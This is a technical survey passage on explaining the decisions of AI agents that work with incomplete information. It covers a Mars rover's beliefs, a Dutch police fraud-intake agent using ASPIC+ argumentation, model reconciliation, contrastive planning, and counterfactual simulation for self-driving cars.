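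A dry run tests the rule against the rover's current beliefs, so if the map shows a drum in the wrong place, the rover may refuse a safe waypoint or accept a dangerous one. Luckcuck and colleagues also recommend formal verification, in which a program checks the agent's code exhaustively. One example they give of a property to verify is that the agent will eventually believe it has reached its destination, but proving this would not establish that the rover had arrived.

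Luckcuck and colleagues' sample answers handle this problem better than most explanations in this section because they give the source of each belief. When the rover goes to a different waypoint from the one planned, it explains that its sensors indicate an obstacle on the route, and it can attach an image for the operator to check. An operator who sees only a shadow on the floor can then overrule the rover. Luckcuck and colleagues had not yet built or tested the proposed design.

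Other BDI agents could record sources too. The Mars rover's program would need to label each belief either as a percept, with its arrival time, or as the expected effect of the rover's own actions. The rover could then explain, "I drilled because I believed I was at the sampling site. I had driven there, but no sensor confirmed my position." The label would not show whether a percept was reliable, which is a particular concern when a neural network interprets the camera image.

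Like the blocks planner, SimpleBDI treats a missing belief as false, so a rover with a broken camera could drive on and explain that there was no obstacle. To avoid this, the rover's program would need to store "checked and found no obstacle" separately from "no information".

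## A police intake agent that works out which missing facts matter

A software agent used by the Dutch police takes in complaints from people who suspect online trade fraud, for instance because they ordered a phone that never arrived. A complaint can leave out important facts, so the agent has to judge whether fraud is likely based on what it has, and decide what to ask next, if anything. Unlike the rover with the broken camera, it distinguishes between a claim that is false and one it has no information about.

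*Argumentative Reasoning in ASPIC+ under Incomplete Information* (Odekerken, Lehtonen and colleagues, 2025) develops the theory and algorithms for such agents. Odekerken is also a member of the Dutch police's AI laboratory. One of the agent's rules, simplified, is that a citizen is usually a victim of fraud if they paid, have waited long enough without receiving anything, and were not dealing with a trusted web shop. Suppose a citizen writes that an order has not arrived after three months, but doesn't mention paying. The agent has no argument for fraud yet, so it asks about the payment. If the citizen did not pay, the rule can never apply and the agent can stop. Otherwise, it asks about the shop.

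### The part of ASPIC+ that the agent needs

ASPIC+, the formalism behind the earlier example of John in Holland Park, has strict and defeasible rules and three ways to attack an argument. The police agent uses only defeasible rules and one form of attack, in which an argument contradicts a final or intermediate conclusion that another argument derives from a rule. The agent's premises are observations, such as what the citizen reports, and it treats them as certain, so no argument can attack them.

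Strict rules would make the rule set harder to maintain. Police staff with no training in argumentation can write and adapt defeasible rules, but it takes an expert to add strict ones without producing irrational results, such as contradictory conclusions.

Odekerken and colleagues also let the designer rank the rules, although the rules in the police's own system are all equally strong. When two arguments contradict each other, the agent compares only the last rule in each, and the argument with the lower-ranked rule cannot defeat the other. A low-ranked rule earlier in an argument does not lower the argument's rank, though another argument can still attack that step. An observation defeats any argument for the opposite conclusion.

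To decide what to accept, the agent computes the grounded extension, the most cautious of Dung's sets. Every conclusion then has one of four statuses:

- **Defended:** the grounded extension contains an argument for it.
- **Out:** there are arguments for it, but the grounded extension defeats them all.
- **Blocked:** there are arguments for it, none of them is in the grounded extension, and the grounded extension does not defeat them all. This is typically a tie.
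- **Unsatisfiable:** there is no argument for it.

The agent rejects the claim of fraud if it is out or unsatisfiable, but the two statuses call for different explanations. If the claim is out, there was a reason to suspect fraud but something outweighs it. If it is unsatisfiable, nothing in the complaint suggests fraud.

### Two unknown facts and one good question

In this invented example, a buyer has paid and nothing has arrived. The agent does not know whether the seller sent the goods or whether the seller gave a false name. It has three rules, where "⇒" means "normally leads to":

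- r1: paid, nothing arrived ⇒ fraud
- r2: false name ⇒ fraud
- r3: goods sent ⇒ no fraud

The third rule covers parcels that go missing in the post. It outranks r1, but r2 and r3 are equally strong. The two unknown facts give four completions:

| Goods sent? | False name? | What happens | Status of "fraud" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | r3 defeats r1 but ties with r2 | Blocked |
| Yes | No | r3 defeats r1 | Out |
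| No | Yes | r1 and r2 apply, with no opposition | Defended |
| No | No | r1 applies, with no opposition | Defended |

The agent should first ask whether the seller sent the goods. If the answer is no, fraud is defended in both remaining rows and the agent can stop. If the answer is yes, it must also ask about the name. Asking about the name first would be worse, because the agent would then have to ask about the goods whatever the answer was.

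Odekerken and colleagues turn this reasoning into two definitions. The designer lists the observations that the agent could still obtain, called "queryables". A conclusion is stable if its status stays the same whichever consistent observations from this list the agent adds. Fraud is defended at first, because r1 applies and the agent has no evidence that the seller sent anything. But it is not stable, because learning that the seller posted a parcel would change its status. Once the agent learns that the seller did not send the goods, fraud is stable. It is then like a safe plan, which works whatever the unknown facts turn out to be.

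An observation is relevant to a status if it belongs to a minimal set of new observations that makes the conclusion stable with that status. A set is minimal if removing any observation from it would leave the conclusion unstable. Equivalently, an observation is relevant if, in some situation that could still arise, adding it makes an unstable conclusion stable with that status.

In the example, only "not sent" is relevant to making fraud defended, while both "sent" and "real name" are relevant to making it out. An agent that looked only for ways to confirm fraud would therefore miss that the name could matter. The intake agent, like the office agent, should run the search for every possible outcome.

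Stability is slightly stricter than a check of all completions, because it also covers situations in which some facts remain unknown. Two yes-or-no facts give four completions but nine situations, since each fact can be true, false or still open. The five extra situations make no difference in the fraud example, but they can in other cases. Suppose one rule sends complaints about foreign sellers to a specialist team, and another sends complaints about Dutch sellers to the same team. The complaint goes to that team in both completions. While the seller's country is unknown, though, neither rule applies, so the agent has no argument for the conclusion and does not count it as stable. It would ask for the country even though the answer cannot change where the complaint goes and would only add a reason for sending it there.

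### How hard it is to find the right question

Odekerken and colleagues prove that the agent can work out a conclusion's current status in polynomial time. The number of arguments can grow exponentially with the number of rules, so their method works with sets of rules instead of listing the arguments.

Stability is harder to compute. Fifteen yes-or-no facts, any of which may still be unknown, give more than 14 million situations. A computer can check any one situation quickly, and a single one in which the status changes refutes stability, but to confirm stability the computer may have to rule out such a change in every situation. Odekerken and colleagues prove that the problem is coNP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Relevance is harder still, because the computer has to find a suitable situation and then test stability in it twice, with and without the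 observation. This problem is Σ₂ᴾ-complete, one level higher in the standard hierarchy of difficulty. Both results hold even if all the rules are equally strong.

Odekerken and colleagues search these situations using answer set programming. The programmer writes rules that describe what counts as a solution, and a general-purpose solver looks for sets of facts that satisfy them. To test whether fraud is stable as defended, the program lets the solver add any consistent observations from the list and rejects every result in which fraud is still defended. Any solution is a counterexample, such as "the seller sent the goods". If the solver finds none, the conclusion is stable.

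Relevance takes repeated calls to the solver. Suppose the agent wants to know whether "false name" is relevant to making fraud defended:

1. The solver guesses "false name, not sent". Fraud is stable as defended with these observations. It is also stable without "false name", so the name made no difference. The program discards this guess and any larger set that contains it.
2. The solver guesses "false name" alone. Fraud is not stable, because adding "sent" would make it blocked. The program discards every subset of "false name, sent".
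3. No guesses remain, so "false name" is not relevant to this status.

Each failed guess eliminates others, so the program doesn't have to try them all. A second version of the algorithm finds all the relevant observations in one search, in about half the time it takes to test them one by one.

### Run times and mistakes

Odekerken and colleagues tested the method on the police's own rule set, which has 43 rules and 60 statements, 30 of which are possible observations. The rules come from the police, but the researchers sampled the observations at random. They drew 25 consistent sets of each size from one to 14 and added the empty set, for 351 in all. They call these sets real-world data, though citizens' complaints may contain quite different combinations of observations. The researchers also generated artificial rule sets of various sizes, and stopped any run after ten minutes.

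For stability, they could compare their method with an earlier, inexact one. The table gives average times in seconds or, where a method could not finish every case, the number of cases it solved.

| Task | Earlier method | New method | New method with ranked rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability, police rules | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Stability, 1,000 statements | 3.3 | 0.1 | 23.7 |
| Stability, 5,000 statements | 82.3 | 1.0 | 25 of 75 solved |
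| Relevance of one observation, police rules | – | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Relevance of one observation, 80 statements | – | 3.2 | 20.6 |
| Relevance of one observation, 150 statements | – | 13 of 75 solved | 13 of 75 solved |

Both methods for checking stability are fast enough for a conversation on the police rules, so the advantage of the new one is accuracy. The earlier method never classifies an unstable conclusion as stable, but it can fail to identify a stable one, as it did for 69 of the 1,689 conclusions checked, or about 4 per cent. An agent that made this mistake would ask a citizen questions whose answers could not affect its verdict, and would wrongly explain that the verdict might still change.

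Working out which observations are relevant is the agent's slowest step. On the police rules, the slowest test of whether a single observation is relevant took 4.8 seconds, or 13.6 seconds with the program that handles ranked rules. To choose a question, the agent needs all the relevant observations, and finding them takes noticeably longer. The search is slowest at the start of an intake, when the agent knows least. The police could reduce this delay by computing the relevant observations for an empty complaint once and storing them, because every intake starts from the same point. With much larger rule sets, the method would often fail to finish in time.

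### What the agent can tell the citizen

In most of the earlier cases, the unknown fact was a hypothetical premise. In the fraud example, the argument from r1 has two premises, that the buyer paid and that nothing arrived, and the agent has observed both. The agent doesn't know whether the seller sent the goods, but that is not a premise, so a reader shown only the argument could not tell that the verdict could change.

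Stability and relevance let the agent explain whether missing facts could change its conclusion, and which ones, which the argument alone does not show. Before anyone has asked about the goods, the agent can say, "This looks like fraud, but that depends on whether the seller sent the goods." If it then learns that the seller did not send them, it can say, "This looks like fraud, whatever name the seller used." The citizen also learns why the agent asked about the goods and not about the seller's name.

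The phrase "whatever else we learn" covers only the observations on the designer's list. It also assumes that the citizen's earlier answers are true, because the agent treats observations as certain. If the bank later finds that the payment never went through, a "stable" verdict of fraud may no longer hold. A more accurate wording would be "If what you have told us is right, none of our remaining questions could change this."

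A conclusion can be stable even if the reason for it changes. In an example from Odekerken and colleagues, a web shop claims to have existed for years, has a page on the review site Trustpilot, and has few reviews. The agent does not know whether the shop registered its web address recently. For now, the shop is suspect because a shop with such a page should have more reviews. If the registration turns out to be recent, the lack of reviews is no longer a good reason for suspicion, but the shop has lied about its age, which is also grounds for suspicion. The agent can therefore say that the shop will remain suspect whatever else it learns, but not that the lack of reviews will remain the reason.

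### Necessary and sufficient reasons

When several arguments support the same verdict, the agent also has to choose which of them to mention. In *Minimality, necessity and sufficiency for argumentation and explanation*, Borg and Bex (2024) select from the arguments that attack or defend the one in question, directly or through a chain of other arguments. They pick out sufficient arguments, which are enough on their own to produce the verdict, and necessary ones, without which the verdict would not follow.

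Suppose B and C both attack A, and nothing attacks B or C. Either one is sufficient for rejecting A, so neither is necessary. But if both rely on the same premise, that premise is necessary.

In the case of the buyer whose seller gave a false name and sent nothing, the arguments from r1 and r2 are each sufficient for fraud. The agent could therefore give the short, true answer "because the seller gave a false name". But a citizen who later discovers that the name was real might withdraw the complaint, although r1 still supports it. The agent could prevent this by adding that the false name is not necessary: "Even with a real name, this would look like fraud." If the police changed r2 to apply only to buyers who had paid, the payment would be necessary to both arguments and would be the fact most worth double-checking.

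Borg and Bex apply their method to a realistic example based on an argumentation system in use at the Dutch police, where it reduces an explanation to the core reasons for a conclusion. The method would not pick out the observation "the seller did not send the goods", which neither attacks nor defends any argument and matters only because it prevents the argument from r3 from ever arising. Necessary and sufficient arguments explain the verdict on arguments the agent already has, while stability concerns arguments that could still appear. An explanation that used both would be: "You paid and nothing arrived, which is enough to suspect fraud. A lost parcel could have been an innocent explanation, but the seller never sent one."

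### Why a graph of uncertain arguments is not enough

Researchers had previously studied stability and relevance on graphs of arguments, without rules or premises. An incomplete argumentation framework is such a graph in which some arguments or attacks are uncertain, and a completion settles each of these as present or absent. It would be convenient to compress the police agent's rules and possible observations into such a graph and reuse the existing algorithms.

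In the example of the suspect web shop, a recent registration creates two arguments together, one that nobody should expect many reviews and one that the shop is lying about its age. The graph treats these as separate uncertain arguments, so one of its completions contains the first without the second, even though no observation could produce that combination. The shop is not suspect in that completion, so the graph fails to show that the suspicion is stable.

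Compression can also make an irrelevant question look relevant. In another of Odekerken and colleagues' examples, a traveller wants to know whether a weather forecast could settle that they should take the train. It cannot, because snow would rule out the bicycle but would usually stop the trains too. The graph, however, has a completion that includes the snow but not the cancelled trains, so the forecast looks relevant and a traveller relying on the graph would wait for it needlessly.

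*Expressivity Results for Structured Argumentation Frameworks with Uncertain Rules and Premises* (Proietti and Yuste-Ginel, 2026) shows that the problem is general and how to fix it. In its small counterexample, a rule from p to q is uncertain, but a rule from q to r is certain. If the first rule holds, there are arguments for both q and r, and otherwise for neither. A plain incomplete framework must also allow the argument for q without the one for r. Adding dependencies to the graph, such as "if this argument is present, so is that one", lets it represent exactly the right completions for uncertain rules and for uncertain premises.

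Uncertain preferences cause a similar problem with attacks. If two arguments contradict each other and nobody knows which is stronger, the first may defeat the second, the second may defeat the first, or each may defeat the other. At least one must defeat the other, but a plain framework with two uncertain attacks also includes the case where neither does. *Some Results about the Expressivity of Preference-Incomplete Structured Argumentation Frameworks* (Yuste-Ginel, 2026) shows that dependencies between attacks solve this too. It conjectures that two simple types are enough: "at least one of these two attacks is present" and "if this attack is present, so is that one".

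A designer can compress the uncertainty without distorting it only by adding dependencies, which must come from the original rules and preferences. The compressed version is also a poorer basis for explanations, because an agent can ask a citizen whether a web address is new but can't sensibly ask whether an argument is present in a graph.

### A remote possibility counts as much as a likely one

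Stability does not depend on how probable each completion is. Suppose the police add a rule, ranked above r1, that there is no fraud if a fire destroyed the seller's stock. Perhaps one warehouse in ten thousand burns down in a given year. Even so, "the seller did not send the goods" no longer makes fraud stable, because somebody still has to rule out a fire. The possibility of a fire prevents stability just as the possibility of a lost parcel does, though lost parcels are far more common. Graded plausibility, as in the umbrella example, would let the agent discount the fire. Without it, the designer has to choose between an agent that asks every buyer about fires and one whose list omits fires, so that "whatever else we learn" tacitly excludes them.

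The same limitation affects the order of the questions. In the simplified police rule, fraud requires that the citizen paid and that the shop is not trusted. If neither fact is known, both are relevant, and the definition does not rank them. Suppose 95 in 100 people who complain have paid, but only half of the shops they complain about are untrusted. An agent that asks about the payment first needs the second question 95 times in 100, so it asks 1.95 questions on average. An agent that asks about the shop first needs the second question only half the time, so it averages 1.5. Odekerken and colleagues point out that the choice of question affects an inquiry's efficiency, but relevance only narrows that choice.

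Sometimes the citizen cannot answer the agent's question. A buyer with no tracking number, for example, may have no way to find out whether the seller sent the goods. The agent can then report that its verdict depends on whether they were sent, but it cannot add that sellers who take the money and stop replying have rarely sent anything, which is probably what the officer reading the complaint would most like to know.

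## The same decision explained by other methods

Other methods of explanation leave out different things than arguments do, and the hospital robot's decision is a simple case for comparing them. The roster shows that the cleaners are off tonight, so the robot takes the corridor without first checking the door. If the door is unlocked, the trip takes 4 minutes and saves battery, but if it is locked, the trip takes 16 minutes, which is a minute too long, and saves none. The lift would have taken 12 minutes and saved no battery.

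### Six explanations of one trip

A robot that explains itself by argument could answer, "I took the corridor because it would let me meet the deadline and save battery, provided the door was unlocked. Cleaners usually lock it at night, but they are off tonight." The listener learns the robot's goals, that it did not know whether the door was unlocked, and an objection to its choice with the reply.

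To explain the decision by expected utility, suppose that on-time delivery is worth 10 points and saved battery 2, and let *p* now be the probability that the door is unlocked. The corridor is worth 12*p*, since a late trip earns nothing, and the lift is worth 10, so the corridor is better if *p* exceeds 5/6, or about 83 per cent. If the robot estimates *p* at 0.95, its explanation is "The corridor was worth 11.4 points and the lift 10."

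The argument omits this threshold. Suppose a security guard locks the door one night in five, and the robot has no rule about the guard. Then *p* is 0.8 and the corridor is worth 9.6 points, less than the lift. A robot that decides by argument still takes the corridor, because it has no argument that the door is locked, and it gives the same explanation as before. A supervisor who reads only the totals, "11.4 against 10", can't tell that the trip depended on a door or that the estimate depended on the roster, so she can't object that the roster is out of date.

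If the supervisor asks "Why the corridor rather than the lift?", the robot could give the contrastive answer "Both arrive on time, but only the corridor saves battery." This answer is short, but both of its claims are true only if the door is unlocked.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the circumstances that would have changed the decision: "If someone had reported the door locked, I would have taken the lift." The supervisor now knows which fact to check, but she may wrongly infer that someone had reported the door unlocked. Other counterfactuals are equally true. For example, the robot would also have taken the lift if the roster had shown the cleaners at work. The program therefore needs a rule for choosing which counterfactual to give.

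Model reconciliation starts from what the listener believes. If the supervisor thinks the cleaners are working as usual, she expects the door to be locked and the robot to take the lift. The robot only needs to tell her that the cleaners are off tonight, and she can work out the rest. A supervisor who had read the roster but did not know that the corridor saves battery would need to be told that instead.

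Feature attribution gives each input a score for its contribution to the decision. One common kind of score, the Shapley value, averages an input's effect over every order in which the inputs could arrive. Suppose the robot has two inputs, the time of night and the roster, and its estimates are as follows:

| What the robot knows | *p* | Corridor's lead over the lift (12*p* − 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.8 | −0.4 |
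| It is night | 0.5 | −4 |
| The cleaners are off | 0.95 | 1.4 |
| Both | 0.95 | 1.4 |

The time changes the lead by −3.6 if it is added first and by nothing if it is added second, so its score is −1.8. The roster changes the lead by 1.8 if it is added first and by 5.4 if it is added second, so its score is 3.6. The scores correctly show that the roster favoured the corridor and the time counted against it, but they don't explain why. The state of the door has no score because it was not an input, although the success of the trip depended on it.

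In *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, Baier, Keane and colleagues describe a similar limit for agents that take many actions in a row. Attribution may show which features influenced an action, but not how the action serves the agent's long-term goal or how the agent expects to handle the consequences.

The table compares the six explanations in the short forms given above.

| Method | Goals shown? | Unknown fact shown? | Likelihood shown? | Alternatives shown? | Faithful to the process? |
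|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument | Yes | Yes, if the designer made it a premise | No | No | Yes, if the robot decides by argument |
| Expected utility | Only within the totals | Only within the totals | Only within the totals | Yes | Yes, if the robot decides by this calculation |
| Contrastive | Yes | No | No | Yes, the one in the question | Compares outcomes, not reasoning |
| Counterfactual | No | In part | No | Yes, the action it would have taken | Describes behaviour, not reasoning |
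| Model reconciliation | Only if the listener has them wrong | No | No | No | Reports the robot's model, not its reasoning |
| Feature attribution | No | No | No | No | Describes sensitivity to inputs, not reasoning |

Longer versions would fill some of the gaps. For example, if an expected-utility explanation included "12 × 0.95" and the meaning of each number, it would show the goals and the likelihood separately.

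### Turning a question into a new planning problem

To answer "why not the lift?", the robot has to work out what would have happened if it had taken the lift. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to do this by planning again. The user asks a question in ordinary language, and the program turns it into a constraint, such as "the plan must use the lift". The planner solves the problem again with that constraint added, and the user compares the new plan with the original. If the new plan raises another question, the user can add a further constraint, and continue until they are satisfied with the explanation or one of the plans. They may also conclude that their own plan is better than any the planner produced.

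Krarup and colleagues first studied what people want to know about plans. They showed 15 participants videos of plans in three scenarios and collected 168 questions, of which 157 were "why" questions.

| What the question was about | Number |
|---|---|
| Why an action is in the plan | 75 |
| Why the plan uses one action rather than another at some point | 35 |
| Why an action is not in the plan | 17 |
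| Why two actions come in a particular order | 10 |
| Why an action happens at a particular time | 14 |
| Not contrastive, or not about the plan | 17 |

Krarup and colleagues count the first five rows, 90 per cent of the questions, as contrastive. For the largest group, they treat leaving the action out as the foil. But people often leave the foil unstated. Krarup and colleagues retell the story of the bank robber Willie Sutton, who, when asked why he robbed banks, replied that this was where the money was. His answer explains why he chose banks over other targets, but not why he was a robber.

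Participants in the study knew the planner's model well, so they had little reason to question its facts. On an earlier project to automate drilling, users began with general questions to check that the model was correct, and asked about particular actions once they trusted it. People working with an agent that has incomplete information may never reach that second stage, because some of the agent's facts remain in doubt.

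The planning method has a similar limitation. It assumes that the user and the planner share actions, objects, goals and essentially the same initial facts, and disagree only about constraints and preferences. If the hospital robot's planner lists "the door is unlocked" as an initial fact, every altered plan will rely on it too. The supervisor can compare 4 minutes with 12, but she will not see the 16 minutes that the corridor takes if the door is locked. She would have to change the initial fact instead of the plan, and the robot could then simulate its original plan with the door locked and show her the late delivery.

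Krarup and colleagues built a program around this process and report that a second user study showed its benefits. Because the method works with any suitable planner, it cannot explain how a particular planner searched for its plan.

### Telling people only what they are missing

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) calls an explanation given purely in the planner's own terms a "soliloquy". The listener may have different beliefs about the initial facts, the goals, or what each action requires and does, so the paper has the robot change the listener's model of the task. The robot could instead choose whatever plan the listener expects, but in the hospital that would mean taking the lift and wasting battery.

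Let *M*ᴿ be the robot's model and *M*ᴴ the person's version of it. The robot's plan is optimal in *M*ᴿ but not in *M*ᴴ, so the person is puzzled. An explanation is a set of changes to *M*ᴴ that brings it closer to *M*ᴿ and makes the plan look better. It is complete if the plan is optimal in the changed model, and minimally complete if no complete explanation has fewer changes. To find one, the program starts from *M*ᴴ, tries changes that match *M*ᴿ, and checks after each whether the plan has become optimal.

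In their example, a robot called Fetch has to carry a block to another place. Before it moves, it must tuck in its arm and lower its torso, or it may topple over. A single action, "tuck", does both. A user who does not know this expects the robot to pick up the block and drive off. The user's model lacks three facts that the robot's model includes: moving requires a tucked arm, moving requires a lowered torso, and tucking the arm also lowers the torso. The minimally complete explanation supplies only the first. With that fact added, the robot's plan is optimal in the user's model too.

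Later information can invalidate such a short explanation. Suppose the user learns that moving also requires a lowered torso, but still doesn't know that "tuck" lowers it. The robot's plan now appears to lack a step. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation monotonic if no remaining difference between the models can invalidate it in this way. Monotonic explanations have to include more detail. The simplest is a list of every difference between the models, which may be far too long to be useful.

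*The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) points out that model reconciliation is also contrastive, because the plan has to compare well with an alternative in the updated model, whether or not the user has named one. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) reports that people in earlier studies, which used maps of a planning problem, understood these explanations and believed they were necessary.

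Incomplete information creates a more serious difficulty. The method only moves the person's model towards the robot's, so it treats anything the robot has merely assumed as a correction to the person's beliefs. Suppose the robot's planner assumes that the door is unlocked, but the supervisor has just found it locked. In her model the corridor is the wrong route, so the program explains the plan by telling her, wrongly, that the door is unlocked. Chakraborti and colleagues mention that the person could negotiate to change the robot's model instead, but their method doesn't compute such changes. If the robot marked its assumptions, it could use the disagreement to ask, "I assumed that the door was unlocked. Have you checked it?"

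The method also requires the robot to know what the person believes. Chakraborti and colleagues assume that it does, and that the person can plan as well as the robot can. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) describes ways to relax these assumptions. The robot can work with an incomplete model of the person, learn from feedback which explanations are enough, or assume that the person has a simplified version of the robot's model.

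### Reconciling two pictures by argument

Another way to manage without a model of the person is to let the person object. Vasileiou, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues*, replace the single message with a dialogue that has four possible moves:

- **Query:** the person asks for an argument in support of a claim.
- **Support:** the agent gives one.
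- **Refute:** either side gives a counterargument.
- **Understand:** either side acknowledges what the other has put forward.

An argument here is a consistent set of premises that logically entails a claim and includes no unnecessary premises. Two arguments are counterarguments to each other if their premises cannot all be true together. At the start, the agent's knowledge entails the decision, but the person's picture of that knowledge does not, and may be empty. The dialogue aims to change that picture so that it entails the decision too. It ends when the person has no more questions or objections and chooses "understand". Vasileiou and colleagues deliberately named this move "understand" rather than "agree" because a person can understand a decision and still think it is wrong.

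In the hospital, the supervisor could start by querying the claim that the corridor was the best route. The robot supports it with the journey time, the saved battery and the premise that the door is unlocked. She refutes this by arguing that the cleaners lock the door at night, and the robot answers that they are off duty. The robot has to state the hypothetical premise at the second move because its conclusion doesn't follow without it. The roster alone is not enough, since it doesn't entail that the door is unlocked.

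However, the robot presents this premise in the same form as the facts it knows. The dialogue also aims to change only what the supervisor believes about the robot's knowledge, not what the robot believes about the door. A supervisor who has seen that the door is locked could therefore come to understand the robot's decision fully, while the robot still doesn't know about the lock and delivers the medicine late.

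Vasileiou and colleagues ran computational and human-subject experiments, including one in which people tried to find out why a home robot had lost its internet connection. They describe the approach as promising.

The agent can also use such a dialogue to estimate what the person believes. *Does Your AI Agent Get You?* (Tang, Vasileiou and Yeoh, 2025) describes a program, Persona, that assigns a probability to each possible set of beliefs and updates it after every argument. Suppose the robot doesn't know whether the supervisor thinks the cleaners are off, or whether she knows that the corridor saves battery. That makes four possibilities, each with a probability of 0.25. The robot argues that the cleaners are off, and her response suggests that she gives this argument a probability of 0.7. The two possibilities in which she accepts it now total 0.7, or 0.35 each, and the other two fall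 to 0.15 each.

People use confidence scales differently, so Persona fits two numbers to each person. One is the rating they give when undecided, and the other is how far their ratings depart from a straight line.

Tang and colleagues recruited 200 people and kept the data from 184. An AI assistant argued that a fictional venue was suitable for a company event. In each of up to five rounds, participants rated their confidence in the assistant's argument, picked one of three counterarguments, and ranked four views of the venue. The Persona method used the earlier rounds to predict the next ranking. Its predictions were significantly better than those of two older argument-based methods in nearly every comparison. In rounds two to four, but not in round five, they were also significantly better than those of a version that used the same two numbers for everyone. In predicting how strongly people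 believed individual arguments, Persona did no better than a version without the two numbers.

This is reasonable evidence that an agent can estimate a person's beliefs from a dialogue, at least when the person chooses from prepared replies. The evidence that it should tailor the calculation to each person is weaker. Tang and colleagues did not test whether people understood decisions better when the agent used the estimates. They plan to use the estimates to generate more persuasive arguments, which could worsen people's understanding if the decision rests on a guess. For example, a robot that has inferred that its supervisor never doubts the roster could persuade her by mentioning the roster and leaving out the door.

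### A planner that answers through a language model

The dialogues above require questions and arguments in formal logic, which few hospital supervisors can write. In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026) use a language model to translate the user's question into a formal one. A planning program computes the answer, and the language model puts it into English. The language model also suggests questions, because people in a pilot study often had trouble thinking of any. Here the language model explains the planner's results, and explaining its own decisions would raise different problems.

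The planner's answers concern conflicts between goals. In one example, a parent wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a match, but dinner and the match are both in the evening. A conflict is a set of goals that the plan cannot achieve together, although it could achieve the others if any one were dropped. A correction is a minimal set of goals to give up so that the rest become possible. If the parent asks how to find time to cook, the answer is to cancel the match.

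In the study, 131 people had 15 minutes to choose among 19 such goals, which had 224 conflicts and 313 possible corrections. Each goal was worth a number of points that neither the planner nor the language model knew, and participants earned a bonus for a high total. One group picked questions from a fixed list and received answers built from templates, while the other could chat with the language model.

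| Measure | Fixed questions (65 people) | Chat (66 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, out of a possible 27 | 20.5 | 20.8 |
| People who reached the maximum | 9 | 10 |
| Average time in minutes | 14.0 | 13.9 |
| Average number of questions | 22.8 | 11.4 |

The difference in scores was not significant. The chat group asked half as many questions, but one chat question can cover several goals, and their questions amounted to an average of 41.7 queries to the planner. They also rated the explanations significantly more helpful. So the chat made the task feel easier without clearly improving the results. Similarly, the contrastive explanations in Winikoff's study raised trust more clearly than understanding.

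People in the chat group who asked more questions tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.33), but the other group showed no such pattern. Fouilhé and colleagues take this as a sign that the chat helps people more when they engage with it. More capable or more motivated participants may also have asked more questions and scored higher. The study used a single planning task and lay participants, so professional planners may not benefit in the same way. Every group received explanations, because an earlier study had found that explaining goal conflicts was better than giving no explanation.

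Fouilhé and colleagues checked 100 of the users' questions and found that the language model had interpreted 91 correctly. They did not check whether its English answers matched the planner's formal ones. Translating the answers is the riskier step when the agent has incomplete information. The planner might return "the corridor, assuming that the door is unlocked", and a language model asked to be brief could shorten this to "the corridor is open".

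### Replaying events with something changed

It is harder to work out what would have happened on a road, because other drivers react. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, by Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2024), presents CEMA, a method that explains a self-driving car's decisions by replaying them in simulation. In one example, a vehicle cuts in front of the car and slows down, and the car changes lanes. CEMA works in three steps:

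1. It rolls the situation back to a moment before the car changed lanes.
2. It simulates what could have happened from there 100 times, with the other vehicles behaving in different ways.
3. It compares the simulations in which the car changed lanes with those in which it did not.

The comparison gives two kinds of cause. CEMA finds the car's purpose by comparing average results, such as the time to the destination, with and without the lane change. It finds what in the traffic prompted the decision by fitting a simple statistical model that predicts the lane change from the vehicles' behaviour, and it treats the most predictive behaviour as the main cause. The passenger can then learn that changing lanes saves time because the other vehicle is slower.

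In another example, the car is turning right at a junction when a vehicle on its left stops. The car infers that the vehicle is waiting to turn left, because stopping would otherwise make no sense, and enters the road without giving way. When the passenger asks how it knew there would be no collision, the car answers, "Vehicle 1 was turning left and stopped." The car had observed the stop but only inferred the turn, so its explanation presents a hypothetical premise as a fact. The passenger can uncover this by asking what would have happened if the vehicle had gone straight on, and the car answers that it would have given way.

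The causes CEMA identified agreed with experts' explanations in all four test scenarios, and it still found the main ones when the researchers increased the number of vehicles in one scenario to 20. Gyevnar and colleagues then asked 54 participants to explain the car's behaviour in their own words, and had 200 others rate a mixture of CEMA's explanations and the best human ones. On average, participants rated CEMA's at least as highly. Those who rated their trust in self-driving cars after reading explanations gave slightly higher ratings than those who did so before, but trust remained low. Several participants said they wanted the car to drive more cautiously, a reasonable wish in the junction example, where the car was relying on a guess about another driver.

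CEMA needs a model that can predict how all the vehicles will behave. Its successor, AXIS, needs only a simulator that can force a vehicle to act differently. Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2025) describe AXIS in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*. A language model queries the simulator for up to ten rounds. It can test what would happen if a vehicle turned or was removed, and it then writes an explanation from the results.

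The researchers tested AXIS with five language models on ten driving scenarios, three of which included hidden vehicles. Another language model, acting as judge, rated the explanations as more correct with AXIS than without it for all five models. When the judge used the explanations to predict where the car was heading, its accuracy rose for four models and stayed the same for the fifth. When it predicted the car's next action, its accuracy rose for two models and fell for three. The correctness ratings unfairly favour AXIS because the researchers counted its best-rated explanation from all the rounds. They plan a study with people, which matters because the judge often marked explanations down for leaving out exact times and distances that people might not want.

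*MACIE* (2025) uses similar replays to explain a result that several agents produced together. It replaces one agent's actions with alternatives, lets the others respond, and averages the results over many repetitions.

### When removing one cause changes nothing

Counterfactuals can mislead when a decision has more than one sufficient reason. Suppose the hospital robot had both the roster and a porter's message that the corridor was open, and either would have been enough for it to take the corridor. It would have made the same choice with only one of them, so removing one input at a time would make both seem irrelevant.

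Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026), in *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, explain a system's behavior by removing sets of things from the scene. In their example, a neural network steers a simulated car along a track, and the car crashes into obstacle 6. A sufficient explanation is a minimal set of obstacles that causes the same crash when all the others are removed. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are one such set, and 1, 5 and 6 are another. A necessary explanation is a minimal set whose removal from the full scene prevents that crash. Removing obstacle 3 alone does not prevent it, because 1, 5 and 6 are still there, but removing 1 and 3 together does.

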